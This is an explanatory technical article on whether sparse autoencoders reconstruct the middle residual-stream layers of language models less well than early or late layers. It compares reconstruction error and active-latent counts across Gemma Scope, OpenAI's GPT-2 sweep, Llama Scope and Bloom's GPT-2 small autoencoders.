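# Are the middle layers of language models harder for sparse autoencoders to reconstruct?

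## What does it mean for a layer to be hard to reconstruct?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that takes an activation vector from inside a language model and approximates it as a sum of a few learned directions. Interpretability researchers train SAEs because raw activations are hard to interpret. Each vector mixes many properties of the text, and its individual coordinates usually don't correspond to any of them. The size of the approximation error depends on the layer. On one view, the middle layers are the hardest to reconstruct, because their activations need more directions per token than those of early or late layers, and even then the SAE misses more of the variation. A test of this view has to specify how difficulty is measured, because "hard to reconstruct" has several meanings and the ranking of two layers can depend on which is used.

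### The residual stream and superposition

A transformer language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries one vector per token through a stack of layers. Each layer contains an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP block, which processes each token separately. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. It starts as the token's embedding. Each block reads from it through a linear map and adds its output back, so at any depth the residual stream is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier blocks. The vector has 768 dimensions in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, and 2,304 in Google's Gemma 2 2B.

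An early reason to suspect the middle layers came from counting neurons. A single MLP block typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so at layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the stream has 100 neurons per dimension before it and another 100 after it. Elhage and colleagues expected such "bottleneck activations" to be unusually hard to interpret, but they did not measure reconstruction error.

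The usual explanation for how so much fits into so few dimensions is superposition, in which the model represents more features than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap. A feature here is a property that the model is thought to represent, such as "this text is in French". *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that overlap causes interference, because reading one feature also picks up any overlapping feature that is active on the same token, but that interference stays rare when most features are zero most of the time. The small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) started to store more features than dimensions as the features became sparser.

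### How a sparse autoencoder works

If activations really are sparse sums of feature directions, a second network might learn those directions from examples. An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns an activation x into a long list of non-negative numbers, most of them zero, and the decoder turns the list back into a vector:

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

Training adjusts the matrices W and the offsets b, and the function σ sets small or negative entries to zero. Each column of W_dec is one learned direction. If 50 entries of f(x) are non-zero on some token, then x̂ is the sum of the 50 corresponding directions, each scaled by its entry, plus the offset b_dec, which is the same for every token.

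*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), a large release of SAEs from Google DeepMind for its Gemma 2 models, calls a learned direction a latent to distinguish it from the features the model is thought to have. The distinction is useful because a latent may match a feature, cover only part of one, or match nothing in the model. An SAE's width is its number of latents, which is usually much larger than the number of dimensions. The narrowest SAEs in Gemma Scope have 16,384 latents.

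Something has to hold down the number of active latents, because reconstruction becomes trivial once that number approaches the number of dimensions. In one family of SAEs a penalty in the training loss does this:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₀

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second counts the active latents and multiplies the count by λ, the sparsity coefficient. Gemma Scope's SAEs are of this kind. They use an activation function named JumpReLU, which gives every latent its own learned threshold and zeroes whatever falls below it. (Older SAEs penalised the sum of the activations instead of their count, which had the side effect of shrinking them.)

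λ works as a price, in units of squared error. The gradient that Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, derive for JumpReLU makes this precise. Training raises a latent's threshold for as long as dropping its weakest activations adds, on average, less than λ to the squared error, and the threshold settles where the two balance. The researcher chooses λ, and the number of active latents is whatever training arrives at. Since the price is in squared error, it means little unless the activations have a common scale. Raw activation norms can differ by orders of magnitude between layers, so Lieberum and colleagues divide the activations at each site by a constant that brings their mean squared norm to one.

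The other family of SAEs has no sparsity penalty. In the OpenAI paper *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) use a TopK SAE, which keeps the k largest latents on each token and sets the rest to zero. k is fixed in advance, and the main training loss is only the squared error. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that giving every token the same number of latents is probably suboptimal.

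This difference matters when comparing layers. With a fixed k, a difficult layer can only produce a larger error. With a fixed λ, it can lead to more active latents, a larger error, or both. The two families are not entirely separate, though, because Rajamanoharan and colleagues also trained JumpReLU SAEs towards a chosen number of active latents by penalising the distance from that target.

### Three measurements

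L0 is the average number of active latents per token:

L0 = E‖f(x)‖₀

where E stands for the average over tokens. A TopK SAE has an L0 of k by construction, or very slightly less if some of the top k entries are zero.

The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) compares the SAE's squared error with the error of a trivial guess, the mean activation x̄:

FVU = E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − x̄‖²

An FVU of 0 means the reconstruction is perfect, and an FVU of 1 means the SAE does no better than predicting the mean activation for every input. FVU can exceed 1 if the SAE does worse than that. Gao and colleagues report the same kind of ratio as normalized MSE.

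Splice loss, also known as delta loss, measures the damage to the model. The researcher runs the language model with x̂ in place of x at one layer and records how much worse its next-token predictions become:

splice loss = prediction loss with x̂ − prediction loss with x

This number is hard to interpret. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from a 16-million-latent SAE, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with 10 percent of GPT-4's compute. The same SAE scored 98.2 percent on an older scale, where zero is the loss from deleting the activation. Deleting the residual stream raises the loss so much that even a poor reconstruction scores well on that scale.

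FVU and splice loss may rank layers differently, because FVU weights all squared error equally, while splice loss counts only the error that later computation turns into worse predictions. Gao and colleagues found no clear relation between the two across the layers of GPT-2 small. Lieberum and colleagues treat splice loss as their primary measure and FVU as secondary, which makes sense for anyone who wants to use the SAEs. But the claim about middle layers is about variance and active latents, so FVU and L0 are the direct way to test it.

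### One curve, read two ways

For a given training method and width, SAEs that use fewer latents (lower L0) typically have more error (higher FVU). To show this trade-off, Rajamanoharan and colleagues train a series of SAEs on one layer at one width, vary λ or k from run to run, and plot the error against L0. This gives the layer's sparsity-fidelity curve, which falls from left to right.

Suppose layer A reaches an FVU of 0.20 at an L0 of 50, while layer B has an FVU of 0.25 at that L0 and reaches 0.20 only at an L0 of 80. Layer B then leaves five percentage points more variance unexplained at an L0 of 50, and needs 30 more latents per token to reach an FVU of 0.20. If we plot FVU against L0 for each layer, the first difference is the vertical gap between the two curves and the second is the horizontal gap. The two differences are therefore not independent pieces of evidence that layer B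 is harder to reconstruct.

The two readings can make the same gap between layers sound small or large, because measured curves of FVU against L0 can be rather flat. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) measured two Gemma Scope SAEs of equal width on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. One had an FVU of 0.245 at an L0 of 42, and the other had an FVU of 0.206 at an L0 of about 82. Nearly doubling the number of active latents therefore reduced the error by only about 16 percent. On a curve with that slope, a layer whose FVU is about 0.04 higher at the same L0 also needs about twice as many active latents to reach the same FVU.

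When a release offers only one SAE per layer, each layer's curve is reduced to a single point. Suppose a penalty-based release has an SAE for layer A with an L0 of 50 and one for layer B with an L0 of 80, both with an FVU of 0.20. A table of FVU alone would rank the layers as equal, even though B uses more latents. If one layer uses more latents and still has the larger error, its curve must be higher at the other layer's L0, because cutting it back to that L0 would normally only increase its error. If it uses more latents and has the smaller error, the two points are not enough to tell which layer is harder. The curves can also cross, so which layer is harder can depend on the L0 at which they are compared.

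### What a fair comparison holds equal

To compare how hard two layers are to reconstruct, we have to match them on either L0 or FVU and compare the other. The comparison also has to meet several other conditions that are easier to overlook.

The first of these is width. Delisle and Tan also measured an SAE with four times as many latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. It reached an FVU of 0.213 at an L0 of 38, both lower than for the narrow SAE, which had an L0 of 42. Gao and colleagues say that comparing errors across widths is "not a fair comparison", because a larger dictionary makes a low error easier to achieve. They note that an infinitely wide SAE could rebuild every activation perfectly, using a single active latent for each, and reveal no structure.

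Training length also affects reconstruction, and it often changes along with width. Lieberum and colleagues trained their 16,384-latent SAEs on 4 billion tokens, most of the wider ones on 8 billion and the million-latent ones on 16 billion, so some of the advantage of the wider SAE on layer 12 may come from longer training. In GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues found that SAEs on earlier layers needed noticeably more tokens to converge. Training the SAEs for all layers on the same small number of tokens would therefore make the early layers look harder to reconstruct than they are, which would make a peak in the middle less likely to appear.

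The measured error also depends on which tokens are used. Lieberum and colleagues and Gao and colleagues both found that tokens late in a text are harder to reconstruct than the first few, but Lieberum and colleagues evaluated on sequences of 1,024 tokens, while Gao and colleagues used 64. Delisle and Tan took one released SAE for layer 6 of Pythia-160M, a small open research model, and changed only the evaluation text. With 128-token passages, its FVU was 0.024. Leaving out the first token of each passage raised it to 0.040, and packing the text into passages of 2,049 tokens raised it to 0.119, almost five times the original figure. The kind of text also matters. Gemma Scope's SAEs did best on formulaic mathematics problems and worst on multilingual parliamentary proceedings.

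The last condition is how the activations are normalized. Dividing all activations by one constant, as in Gemma Scope, leaves FVU unchanged because the constant cancels from the ratio. Gao and colleagues instead subtract from each vector the average of its own coordinates, scale the vector to length one, and compute the error on the result, so that a long vector counts no more than a short one. In raw activations, a vector ten times as long as its neighbours can contribute a hundred times as much to the squared error. GPT-2 small has such vectors at the first token of a text in most layers, but not in the earliest layers or the last one. Switching between the two conventions can therefore change FVU much more in some layers than in others, which distorts a comparison by depth.

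### Which layers are the middle

The same layer number can fall at very different depths in different models. Layer 8 is three quarters of the way through GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, but about a fifth of the way through Gemma 2 9B, which has 42. "Middle" therefore has to mean relative depth, and a reasonable range is roughly 40 to 60 percent of the way through. Counting from zero, that gives layers 4 to 6 in GPT-2 small, 10 to 14 in Gemma 2 2B and 16 to 24 in Gemma 2 9B. Delisle and Tan also chose layers by relative depth, training SAEs on the middle block of ten models, from layer 3 of a 6-layer model to layer 40 of an 80-layer one. The SAEs that Gao and colleagues scaled up are three quarters of the way through GPT-2 small and five sixths of the way through the GPT-4 models, so on their own they are evidence about late layers.

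The question is whether layers in that band have higher sparsity-fidelity curves than the layers before and after them, and if so, why. Middle layers may have more features active on a typical token, so an SAE needs more latents to represent them. Massive activations (extremely large values in a few dimensions at a few tokens) may distort FVU more at some depths than at others. Training choices, such as using the same λ for every layer, may give SAEs at different layers different L0s and errors even when the activations are equally easy to reconstruct. Or the middle layers may contain structure that a sum of a few fixed directions approximates poorly.

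## What did Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic report?

Google DeepMind and OpenAI have both trained SAEs at many depths of a model, and neither reports that the middle layers of the residual stream are the hardest to reconstruct. OpenAI reports error by layer most clearly, for GPT-2 small, where the error peaks near the end of the network. Google DeepMind describes performance as changing smoothly with depth and does not rank the layers. Anthropic's best-known SAEs cover a single layer. Some indirect support for the claim about middle layers comes from the outputs of individual blocks in GPT-2 small and from the latent counts in Google's file names.

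### Error by depth in GPT-2 small

OpenAI's sweep covered four kinds of location: the residual stream after an attention block, the residual stream after an MLP block, and the outputs of those two blocks before the model adds them to the stream. Gao and colleagues call these outputs deltas. For several other metrics, they compare layers using SAEs with 32,768 latents and a TopK budget of k = 32, and the error profile probably comes from the same set. Using the same k at every layer makes the errors directly comparable.

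In the residual stream of GPT-2 small, the normalized MSE is lowest in the early layers and grows with depth until it drops at the end of the network. Gao and colleagues say in one passage that it drops at the final layer and in another that it drops at the last two, so the hardest of the twelve layers to reconstruct is the tenth or eleventh. The middle layers are therefore harder than the early ones, as the claim predicts, but easier than most of the late ones.

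Undertraining probably doesn't explain the rise, because it would mostly increase the error in the early layers, where SAEs converge more slowly. The best learning rate varied with layer and location, but only within a factor of two.

The error for the deltas, which are what each block writes to the residual stream, instead peaks around layer 6, in the middle of the model. Gao and colleagues report no other peak in the middle. The error for attention outputs falls sharply at the final layer.

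The two profiles are compatible because the residual stream is a running sum of these outputs. Its error could keep growing for several layers after the individual outputs start getting easier to reconstruct. This explanation is plausible, but Gao and colleagues do not test it.

A large error on a block's output can also be small relative to the stream, because, as Lieberum and colleagues point out, the output of any one block is typically a small fraction of the stream. If a block's output has a tenth of the stream's variance and an SAE fails to explain half of that variance, the FVU is 0.5 for the output, but an error of the same size in the stream would add only 0.05 to the stream's FVU. Error on block outputs is therefore a poor guide to error on the stream.

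Splice loss gets worse all the way through the network, including at the end, where normalized MSE improves. The hardest layer in GPT-2 small is therefore around layer 6 for block outputs, the tenth or eleventh layer for error on the residual stream, and the last layer for splice loss. This makes GPT-2 small ambiguous as evidence about depth unless the measurement is specified.

### Single layers of GPT-4 and Claude

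Gao and colleagues ran most of their other experiments on one layer per model. They used layer 8 of GPT-2 small and a layer five sixths of the way through the GPT-4 models. They chose layers near the end of the network because they expected these to contain "many features without being specialized for next-token predictions", not because the layers were easy or hard to reconstruct. Early SAEs on the last layer of GPT-2 small had also given qualitatively worse results than those on layer 8.

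Gao and colleagues also found a trade-off between earlier and later layers on metrics other than reconstruction. Latents from earlier layers are easier to describe as short patterns of tokens. Latents from later layers better match properties chosen in advance, such as the sentiment of a text, and removing one of them affects fewer of the model's next-token predictions. A layer near the end, but before the last one, is a reasonable compromise for finding interpretable latents. These results don't show whether the middle layers are harder to reconstruct, and the researchers describe a depth sweep only for GPT-2 small.

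Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), which trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, has the same limitation. Lieberum and colleagues list it with OpenAI's paper among the studies of more modern models that focus on the residual stream at a single layer. The largest of Anthropic's SAEs had 34 million latents, of which, as Gao and colleagues note, only 12 million were alive. (They count a latent as dead if it has not activated in 10 million tokens.)

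Results from one layer can't show how reconstruction error varies with depth, however large the SAE. If an SAE had an FVU of 0.3 at some layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, we would need to measure other layers of the same model in the same way to tell whether that was high or low. Comparing it with OpenAI's figure for GPT-4 would not help, because the two SAEs differ in model, width, training method and text as well as depth. Both models are also proprietary, so outside researchers can't measure the missing layers.

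### What Gemma Scope states about depth

Google DeepMind set out to fill this gap with Gemma Scope, whose first release has more than 400 SAEs, or over 2,000 counting the versions with different sparsity. Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs at every layer because circuit analysis, which traces a computation through successive parts of a model, needs an SAE at each step. In each layer, they trained SAEs on the attention outputs, the MLP outputs and the residual stream after the MLP block.

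The SAEs cover the residual stream at every layer at two widths per model: about 16,000 and 65,000 latents for Gemma 2 2B, and about 16,000 and 131,000 for Gemma 2 9B. The million-latent SAEs for these models cover only three depths, roughly a quarter, a half and three quarters of the way through. The SAEs for the 27B model are at the same three relative depths. Measurements at three depths could reveal a broad peak in reconstruction error in the middle, but they leave out both ends of the network, including the last layers, where the error in GPT-2 small drops.

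Lieberum and colleagues varied λ at each location, so their release has several points on every layer's sparsity-fidelity curve. Their main results plot these curves only for the middle of each model, at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. An appendix adds curves for roughly evenly spaced layers. Lieberum and colleagues comment only that these show performance is consistent and varies smoothly throughout the models.

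That comment is evidence against a sudden jump between neighbouring layers, but it is compatible with almost any other profile, including a gentle peak halfway through the network or a smooth climb all the way to the end. It is also about fidelity in general and doesn't separate splice loss from FVU, although the two move in opposite directions at the end of GPT-2 small. The paper's text gives no FVU by layer, so it is wrong to cite Gemma Scope as having either reported that middle layers are harder or ruled it out.

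Lieberum and colleagues do discuss how sites compare. FVU is about the same for attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream, but splice loss is consistently higher for the residual stream. They conjecture that this is because earlier layers can affect later ones only through the residual stream, so a small relative error there does more damage than a large relative error in one block's output. If they are right, a high splice loss can reflect an activation's role in the model, even when the SAE reconstructs it no worse than others.

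### Latent counts in the file names

Google named each SAE's folder after its average L0, so its repositories' file lists show how many latents the SAEs use on average at each layer, though not their error. The counts below come from *gemma-scope-2b-pt-res* and *gemma-scope-9b-pt-res*, Google's repositories for the residual-stream SAEs of the two models.

| Model | Layer | Relative depth | Width | L0 of the released SAEs |
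|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2 | 12% | 16k | 13, 24, 53, 142, 304 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10 | 42% | 16k | 21, 39, 77, 166, 395 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 16 | 65% | 65k | 21, 38, 69, 128, 244 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 20 | 50% | 131k | 11, 19, 34, 53, 62, 114, 221, 276 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 36 | 88% | 131k | 10, 17, 30, 51, 93, 180 |

(Layer 2 has a further folder labelled 141, next to the one labelled 142.)

In the 2B model, the five SAEs that Google lists for layer 10 all use more latents than their counterparts at layer 2, by between 17 percent and just over 60 percent. We would expect this if middle layers needed more active directions than early ones. There is less evidence for the model's late layers. For layer 20, Neuronpedia, a website for browsing SAE latents, uses an SAE of the same width with an L0 of 71. That is close to the 77 at layer 10, but we don't know this SAE's λ, so it could fall anywhere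 on the layer's curve.

Google's list for layer 16 has a top value of 244 latents, against 395 at layer 10. These values are not comparable because the layer 16 SAEs are four times as wide and had twice as many training tokens. The difference therefore doesn't show that the number of latents has started to fall by layer 16.

For the 9B model, we can compare a middle layer, 20, with a late one, 36. Layer 20 has eight SAEs and layer 36 has six, so they don't pair up directly. Layer 20 probably has more because Lieberum and colleagues also trained SAEs of different widths there to study the effect of dictionary size. Among those SAEs, a λ of 0.0006 gives an L0 of about 50, which fits the folder labelled 53. If we set aside 53 and 276, the remaining six L0 values at layer 20 grow by a factor of 1.7 to 1.9 at each step, as do the six that Google lists for layer 36. If we pair the values in order,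 the middle layer uses 10 to 23 percent more latents than the late one.

This pairing is a guess based on the spacing of the numbers, but it suggests that the middle layer uses more latents than an early layer in one model and more than a late layer in the other. Because the two comparisons come from different models at different widths, they do not show how the number of latents varies across the layers of either model.

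These comparisons also depend on whether the λ values match. λ is comparable between layers because the activations share a common scale, and Lieberum and colleagues used one learning rate throughout, but they do not list the λ values by layer. The files for the 9B model do include these values. *Removing SAEs with LR != 7e-5*, a change that Aric proposed and Google accepted, added the λ values for the residual stream and removed some SAEs with other learning rates, which had not been meant for release. The folder names alone don't show whether the SAEs in a pair had the same λ.

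Differences in L0 between layers may partly reflect the range of λ used in training. In the Hugging Face discussion *Variation of average L0 across layers*, the user sjgerstner listed the lowest L0 at each layer for another part of the release, the 2B transcoders. (A transcoder is like an SAE, but it predicts the output of an MLP block from the block's input.) The values lie between 49 and 95 up to layer 10, fall from 88 to 5 at layer 11, and then rise slowly to 41 at the last layer. Such a large drop between neighbouring layers is more likely to come from a change in the range of λ than from the model. A reply in the same discussion attributed it partly to adjusted sweep ranges, but the passage cited from the paper is about the width ladder, and the person who replied then described the answer as an interpretation. The residual-stream lists above show no similar drop, but they cover only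 five layers, which is too few to rule one out.

Even if the λ values do match, a higher L0 would not show that a layer is harder to reconstruct. λ is the penalty for each active latent, so training settles where one more active latent would reduce the error by exactly λ. With equal λ, the two layers therefore end up at points where their sparsity-fidelity curves are equally steep, but the heights of the curves at those points can be very different.

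A layer can use more latents than another and still have a lower error, as a made-up example shows. Suppose the error at each layer is c + a/L0, where c is the part that remains however many latents are used and a/L0 is the part that shrinks as L0 rises. With λ at 0.0006, the best L0 is the square root of a/λ. A layer with c = 0.30 and a = 1.5 settles at an L0 of 50 and an error of 0.33. A second layer with c = 0.10 and a = 6 settles at an L0 of 100 and an error of 0.16. Even at an L0 of 50, the second layer's error would be only 0.22.

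So a high L0 at a given λ means that many latents reduce the reconstruction error enough to outweigh the sparsity penalty. That can happen because a layer has a lot of structure that an SAE captures well. A layer with a lot of variation that no latent captures would instead have a low L0 and a high error. The file names are consistent with more features being active in the middle layers, but they can't show that those layers are harder to reconstruct without the FVU of the same SAEs.

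### Equal targets in Gemma Scope 2

Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), released in December 2025, removes much of this ambiguity. It covers five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. In the first release, L0 was an outcome of training. In the technical paper for the second, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) set a target for it, written here as T:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ (2/T) (‖f(x)‖₀ − T)²

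The penalty is zero when the number of active latents equals T and grows as the number moves away from T in either direction. With the same T at every layer, differences in difficulty between layers must appear mainly as differences in reconstruction error, much as they do with a TopK SAE.

The targets are the same across all five models. Every layer has SAEs with targets of 10 and 100, at widths of about 16,000 and 256,000 latents. The layers 25, 50, 65 and 85 percent of the way through each model have a larger set, with targets of 10, 50 and 150 and, for the residual stream, widths up to a million. This release is a much better basis for comparing a middle layer with earlier and later ones than the first release was, although the larger set again leaves out the first and last layers.

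The match in L0 is approximate. The penalty is nearly flat close to the target T, so an extra latent that greatly reduces error is worth keeping even if it takes the count above T. Layers where extra latents reduce error more should therefore settle further above the target. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the post that accompanied the release, puts the L0 of the "medium" SAEs between 30 and 60, while the technical paper lists a target of 50. A careful comparison has to use the L0 that each SAE actually reaches.

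McDougall and colleagues plot the trade-off between sparsity and fidelity for SAEs in the middle of the network. As in the first release, they find that FVU is similar across sites while splice loss is higher for the residual stream. Their plots at several depths show how often latents activate and how easy they are to interpret. They do not report FVU by layer, so the paper neither supports nor contradicts a peak in the middle layers.

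The training method also changed in other ways, so combining errors from the two releases is risky. McDougall and colleagues added a penalty on latents that activate very often, and report that an aggressive version can eliminate every latent active on more than 10 percent of tokens. They also used a Matryoshka loss, which trains smaller portions of the dictionary to reconstruct the activation on their own, so the first latents tend to be the most general. Both changes restrict the dictionary, which could raise the error. If some layers rely more than others on frequently active latents, the penalty would raise the error more in those layers.

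The paper's one remark about depth is in an appendix on training its multi-layer models, which spread their latents over several layers. The layers in these models share a budget of active latents, and training determines how many each layer gets. McDougall and colleagues observe that this number rises through the network and drops near the end. They normalize each layer separately, so a layer does not get more latents simply because its vectors are longer.

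This shape is closer to OpenAI's error profile for the residual stream of GPT-2 small than to a peak in the middle. The resemblance is weak evidence on its own, because the remark includes no numbers and the latents work differently from an SAE's. In a multi-layer model, a latent reads from one layer but can also help reconstruct later layers, so the number of latents that read from layer 10 is not the number an SAE would need to reconstruct layer 10.

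Some of these multi-layer models are cross-layer transcoders, which Anthropic introduced and used in its 2025 work on circuit tracing to follow a computation through a model. McDougall and colleagues describe them as reconstructing the outputs of MLP blocks from their inputs. Even a complete list of their errors by layer would therefore show how well they reconstruct MLP outputs, not the residual stream. In GPT-2 small, the error on MLP outputs peaks several layers before the error on the residual stream.

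## Does the pattern appear when released autoencoders are measured alike?

Google's papers do not list FVU by layer, but other researchers can measure its public SAEs. Delisle and Tan evaluated 44 released SAEs, including some at three depths in each of four models. In all four models, the late layer is harder to reconstruct than the middle one. The middle layer is harder than the early one in two models and easier in a third. In the fourth, which of the two is harder depends on the SAE's width.

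### Three depths in four models

Delisle and Tan ran the SAEs on Wikipedia articles from WikiText-103, a standard dataset, in contexts of 128 tokens. They measured FVU and L0 on the same text, using up to 100,000 activations per SAE and excluding the special tokens that mark the start and end of a text. Three of the four models are Google's, and the other is Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The Llama SAEs come from *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024), a suite of 256 SAEs that covers every layer.

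The early layers in the table are 22 to 31 percent of the way through their models, the middle layers 50 to 54 percent, and the late layers 86 to 88 percent. Each cell gives the total FVU, with the layer and L0 in brackets.

| Model | Width | Early layer | Middle layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 16k | 0.186 (layer 6, L0 76) | 0.206 (layer 12, L0 82) | 0.248 (layer 22, L0 72) |
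| Gemma 2 9B | 16k | 0.228 (layer 9, L0 114) | 0.181 (layer 21, L0 127) | 0.251 (layer 35, L0 122) |
| Gemma 3 1B | 16k | 0.061 (layer 7, L0 58) | 0.124 (layer 13, L0 61) | 0.200 (layer 22, L0 62) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32k | 0.404 (layer 6, L0 31) | 0.371 (layer 16, L0 32) | 0.420 (layer 27, L0 29) |

The rows cannot be compared with each other because the releases differ in L0, width and training method, but comparisons within a row are much fairer.

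The error rises most steeply in Gemma 3 1B, where it doubles between the early and middle layers and grows by another 60 percent by the late one. The SAEs on the later layers also use slightly more latents per token, so greater sparsity can't explain their higher error. A sparser SAE on the early layer has an FVU of 0.080 with 20 latents per token, which is lower than the middle layer's FVU with 61.

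Gemma 2 2B has the same order with smaller gaps. The late-layer SAE reaches an FVU of 0.248 with 72 active latents, while a middle-layer SAE reaches 0.245 with 42. This is the opposite of what we would expect if the middle layer were harder to reconstruct than the late one. The middle layer does need more active latents than the early layer.

In Gemma 2 9B, the middle layer is the easiest of the three to reconstruct. One of its SAEs has an FVU of 0.249 with 35 latents per token. The late layer needs 122 latents to reach a similar FVU, and the early layer still has an FVU of 0.264 with 58.

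In Llama 3.1 8B, the FVU also dips slightly at the middle layer. The dip also appears at the larger width of 131,072 latents, where the FVU is 0.334 at the early layer, 0.318 at the middle layer and 0.360 at the late layer, with L0 between 32 and 35. He and colleagues trained these SAEs with a TopK budget of 50. L0 is lower in Delisle and Tan's measurements probably because of a threshold in the released versions, which can let through fewer latents than the original budget.

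### A wider dictionary changes the order in Gemma 2 9B

For the two Gemma 2 models, Delisle and Tan measured two SAEs at each layer and width, which is enough to estimate every layer's FVU at the same L0. The estimates below are for an L0 of 70, which lies between the two measured values in every case. They assume that FVU falls linearly with the logarithm of L0 between the two SAEs.

| Model | Width | Early layer | Middle layer | Late layer |
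|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 16k | 0.191 | 0.215 | 0.251 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 65k | 0.144 | 0.179 | 0.202 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 16k | 0.254 | 0.212 | 0.285 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 131k | 0.158 | 0.166 | 0.204 |

Matching L0 leaves the order in the first table unchanged, but changing the width alters it. In Gemma 2 9B, the dip in FVU at the middle layer disappears with the wider dictionary, and the early layer becomes slightly easier to reconstruct than the middle one. This reversal doesn't depend on the interpolation, since it also appears between individual SAEs. At the larger width, an SAE on the early layer has an FVU of 0.173 with 49 active latents, while one on the middle layer has a slightly higher FVU of 0.175 even with 58.

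Widening the dictionary reduces the error most at the early layer in all four models. In Gemma 2 9B, an eightfold increase in width cuts the error by 38 percent at the early layer, 22 percent at the middle layer and 28 percent at the late layer. The reduction is also smallest at the middle layer in the two smaller Gemma models, while in Llama 3.1 8B it is almost the same at the middle and late layers.

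One possible reason is that early activations still depend heavily on the current token. Gemma 2's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so a dictionary of 16,384 latents can't give each token its own direction, while a wider dictionary can cover more of them. The middle layers may have less of this token-specific structure to capture. Another possible reason is that Google trained its wider Gemma 2 SAEs on more text, and SAEs on early layers may need more text to converge.

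Whatever the cause, using wider autoencoders makes the middle layers of the Gemma models look harder to reconstruct relative to the early and late layers. This gives some support to the claim about middle layers, but the late layer still has the highest error at every width Delisle and Tan measured.

### How far three depths can go

Three measurements per model are enough to rank those three layers, and the differences in L0 are too small to change most of the rankings. In Gemma 2 2B, for example, doubling L0 lowers the FVU by about 0.04. The middle and late SAEs in the first table differ in L0 by about 13 percent, which would change the FVU by less than 0.01, but their FVUs differ by 0.042. The early and middle layers of Gemma 2 9B are nearly tied, and a second training run might reverse their order, since each figure comes from a single trained SAE.

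Three measurements can't locate a model's hardest layer. It could lie between the measured middle and late layers, for example 70 percent of the way through, or after the late one. There are no measurements in the first fifth or last tenth of any model, so they would miss the final drop that OpenAI found in GPT-2 small. A narrow peak at some other middle layer is possible, but Lieberum and colleagues describe performance in Gemma 2 as varying smoothly with depth, which makes such a peak unlikely in the two Gemma 2 models.

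Another limitation is that these figures use total FVU, and the order in Gemma 2 9B changes again with content FVU, which excludes the direction with the most variance.

A second set of measurements shows how important it is to use the same evaluation for every layer. Neuronpedia publishes results from SAE Bench, a collection of standard tests for SAEs. Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k* gives an explained variance of 0.75 at an L0 of 80 for the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, measured on the Pile, a varied text collection. Delisle and Tan's figures imply 0.79 at almost the same L0. For the early layer of Gemma 2 9B, Neuronpedia's figure is higher than Delisle and Tan's. Its *9-gemmascope-res-16k* gives 0.79, while their two SAEs of that width explain 0.74 and 0.77, although a difference in L0 may account for some of this gap.

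A shift of 0.04 is as large as many of the gaps between layers. In Gemma 2 2B, taking the middle layer's error from SAE Bench and the late layer's from Delisle and Tan gives an FVU of about 0.25 for both, which hides the rise from the middle layer to the late one.

### All the way through GPT-2 small

Joseph Bloom (2024), in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, published figures for every layer. Bloom trained twelve SAEs, each with about 25,000 latents, on 300 million tokens of web text. The SAEs read the residual stream just before each layer, as the configuration on Neuronpedia's *6-RES-JB* shows. The first SAE reads the embedding and the last reads the stream after eleven of the twelve layers, so none covers the final layer's output.

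| Layers already applied | FVU | L0 | Prediction loss with the SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.009 | 12 | 3.32 |
| 1 | 0.016 | 15 | 3.33 |
| 2 | 0.019 | 19 | 3.37 |
| 3 | 0.030 | 26 | 3.48 |
| 4 | 0.042 | 33 | 3.44 |
| 5 | 0.051 | 44 | 3.45 |
| 6 | 0.061 | 50 | 3.44 |
| 7 | 0.069 | 57 | 3.45 |
| 8 | 0.074 | 65 | 3.45 |
| 9 | 0.080 | 71 | 3.45 |
| 10 | 0.089 | 54 | 3.52 |
| 11 | 0.067 | 59 | 3.57 |

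(Without an SAE, the model's loss is about 3.3.)

From the embedding to the stream after nine layers, each SAE uses more latents than the one before it and still has a larger error. These layers therefore get steadily harder to reconstruct, at least with this training method. The error (FVU) is highest after ten layers, but that SAE uses fewer latents than the one after nine, so we can't tell from these results which of the two is harder to reconstruct. After eleven layers, the error and the number of latents used are both close to their values after seven. Bloom reads the results the same way in the accompanying training report, *GPT2 Small Residual Stream Sparse AutoEncoders*, saying that reconstruction gets worse in later layers but improves before the end.

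The rise in L0 is weaker evidence than the rise in FVU. Bloom used an older kind of SAE that penalises the sum of the latents' activations, and kept the penalty's coefficient the same at every layer. Vectors in the residual stream get longer with depth. If a vector doubles in length, its squared error quadruples while the penalty only doubles, so the penalty does less to limit the number of active latents in later layers. Georg Lang pointed this out to Bloom, who agreed that it would explain the trend in L0.

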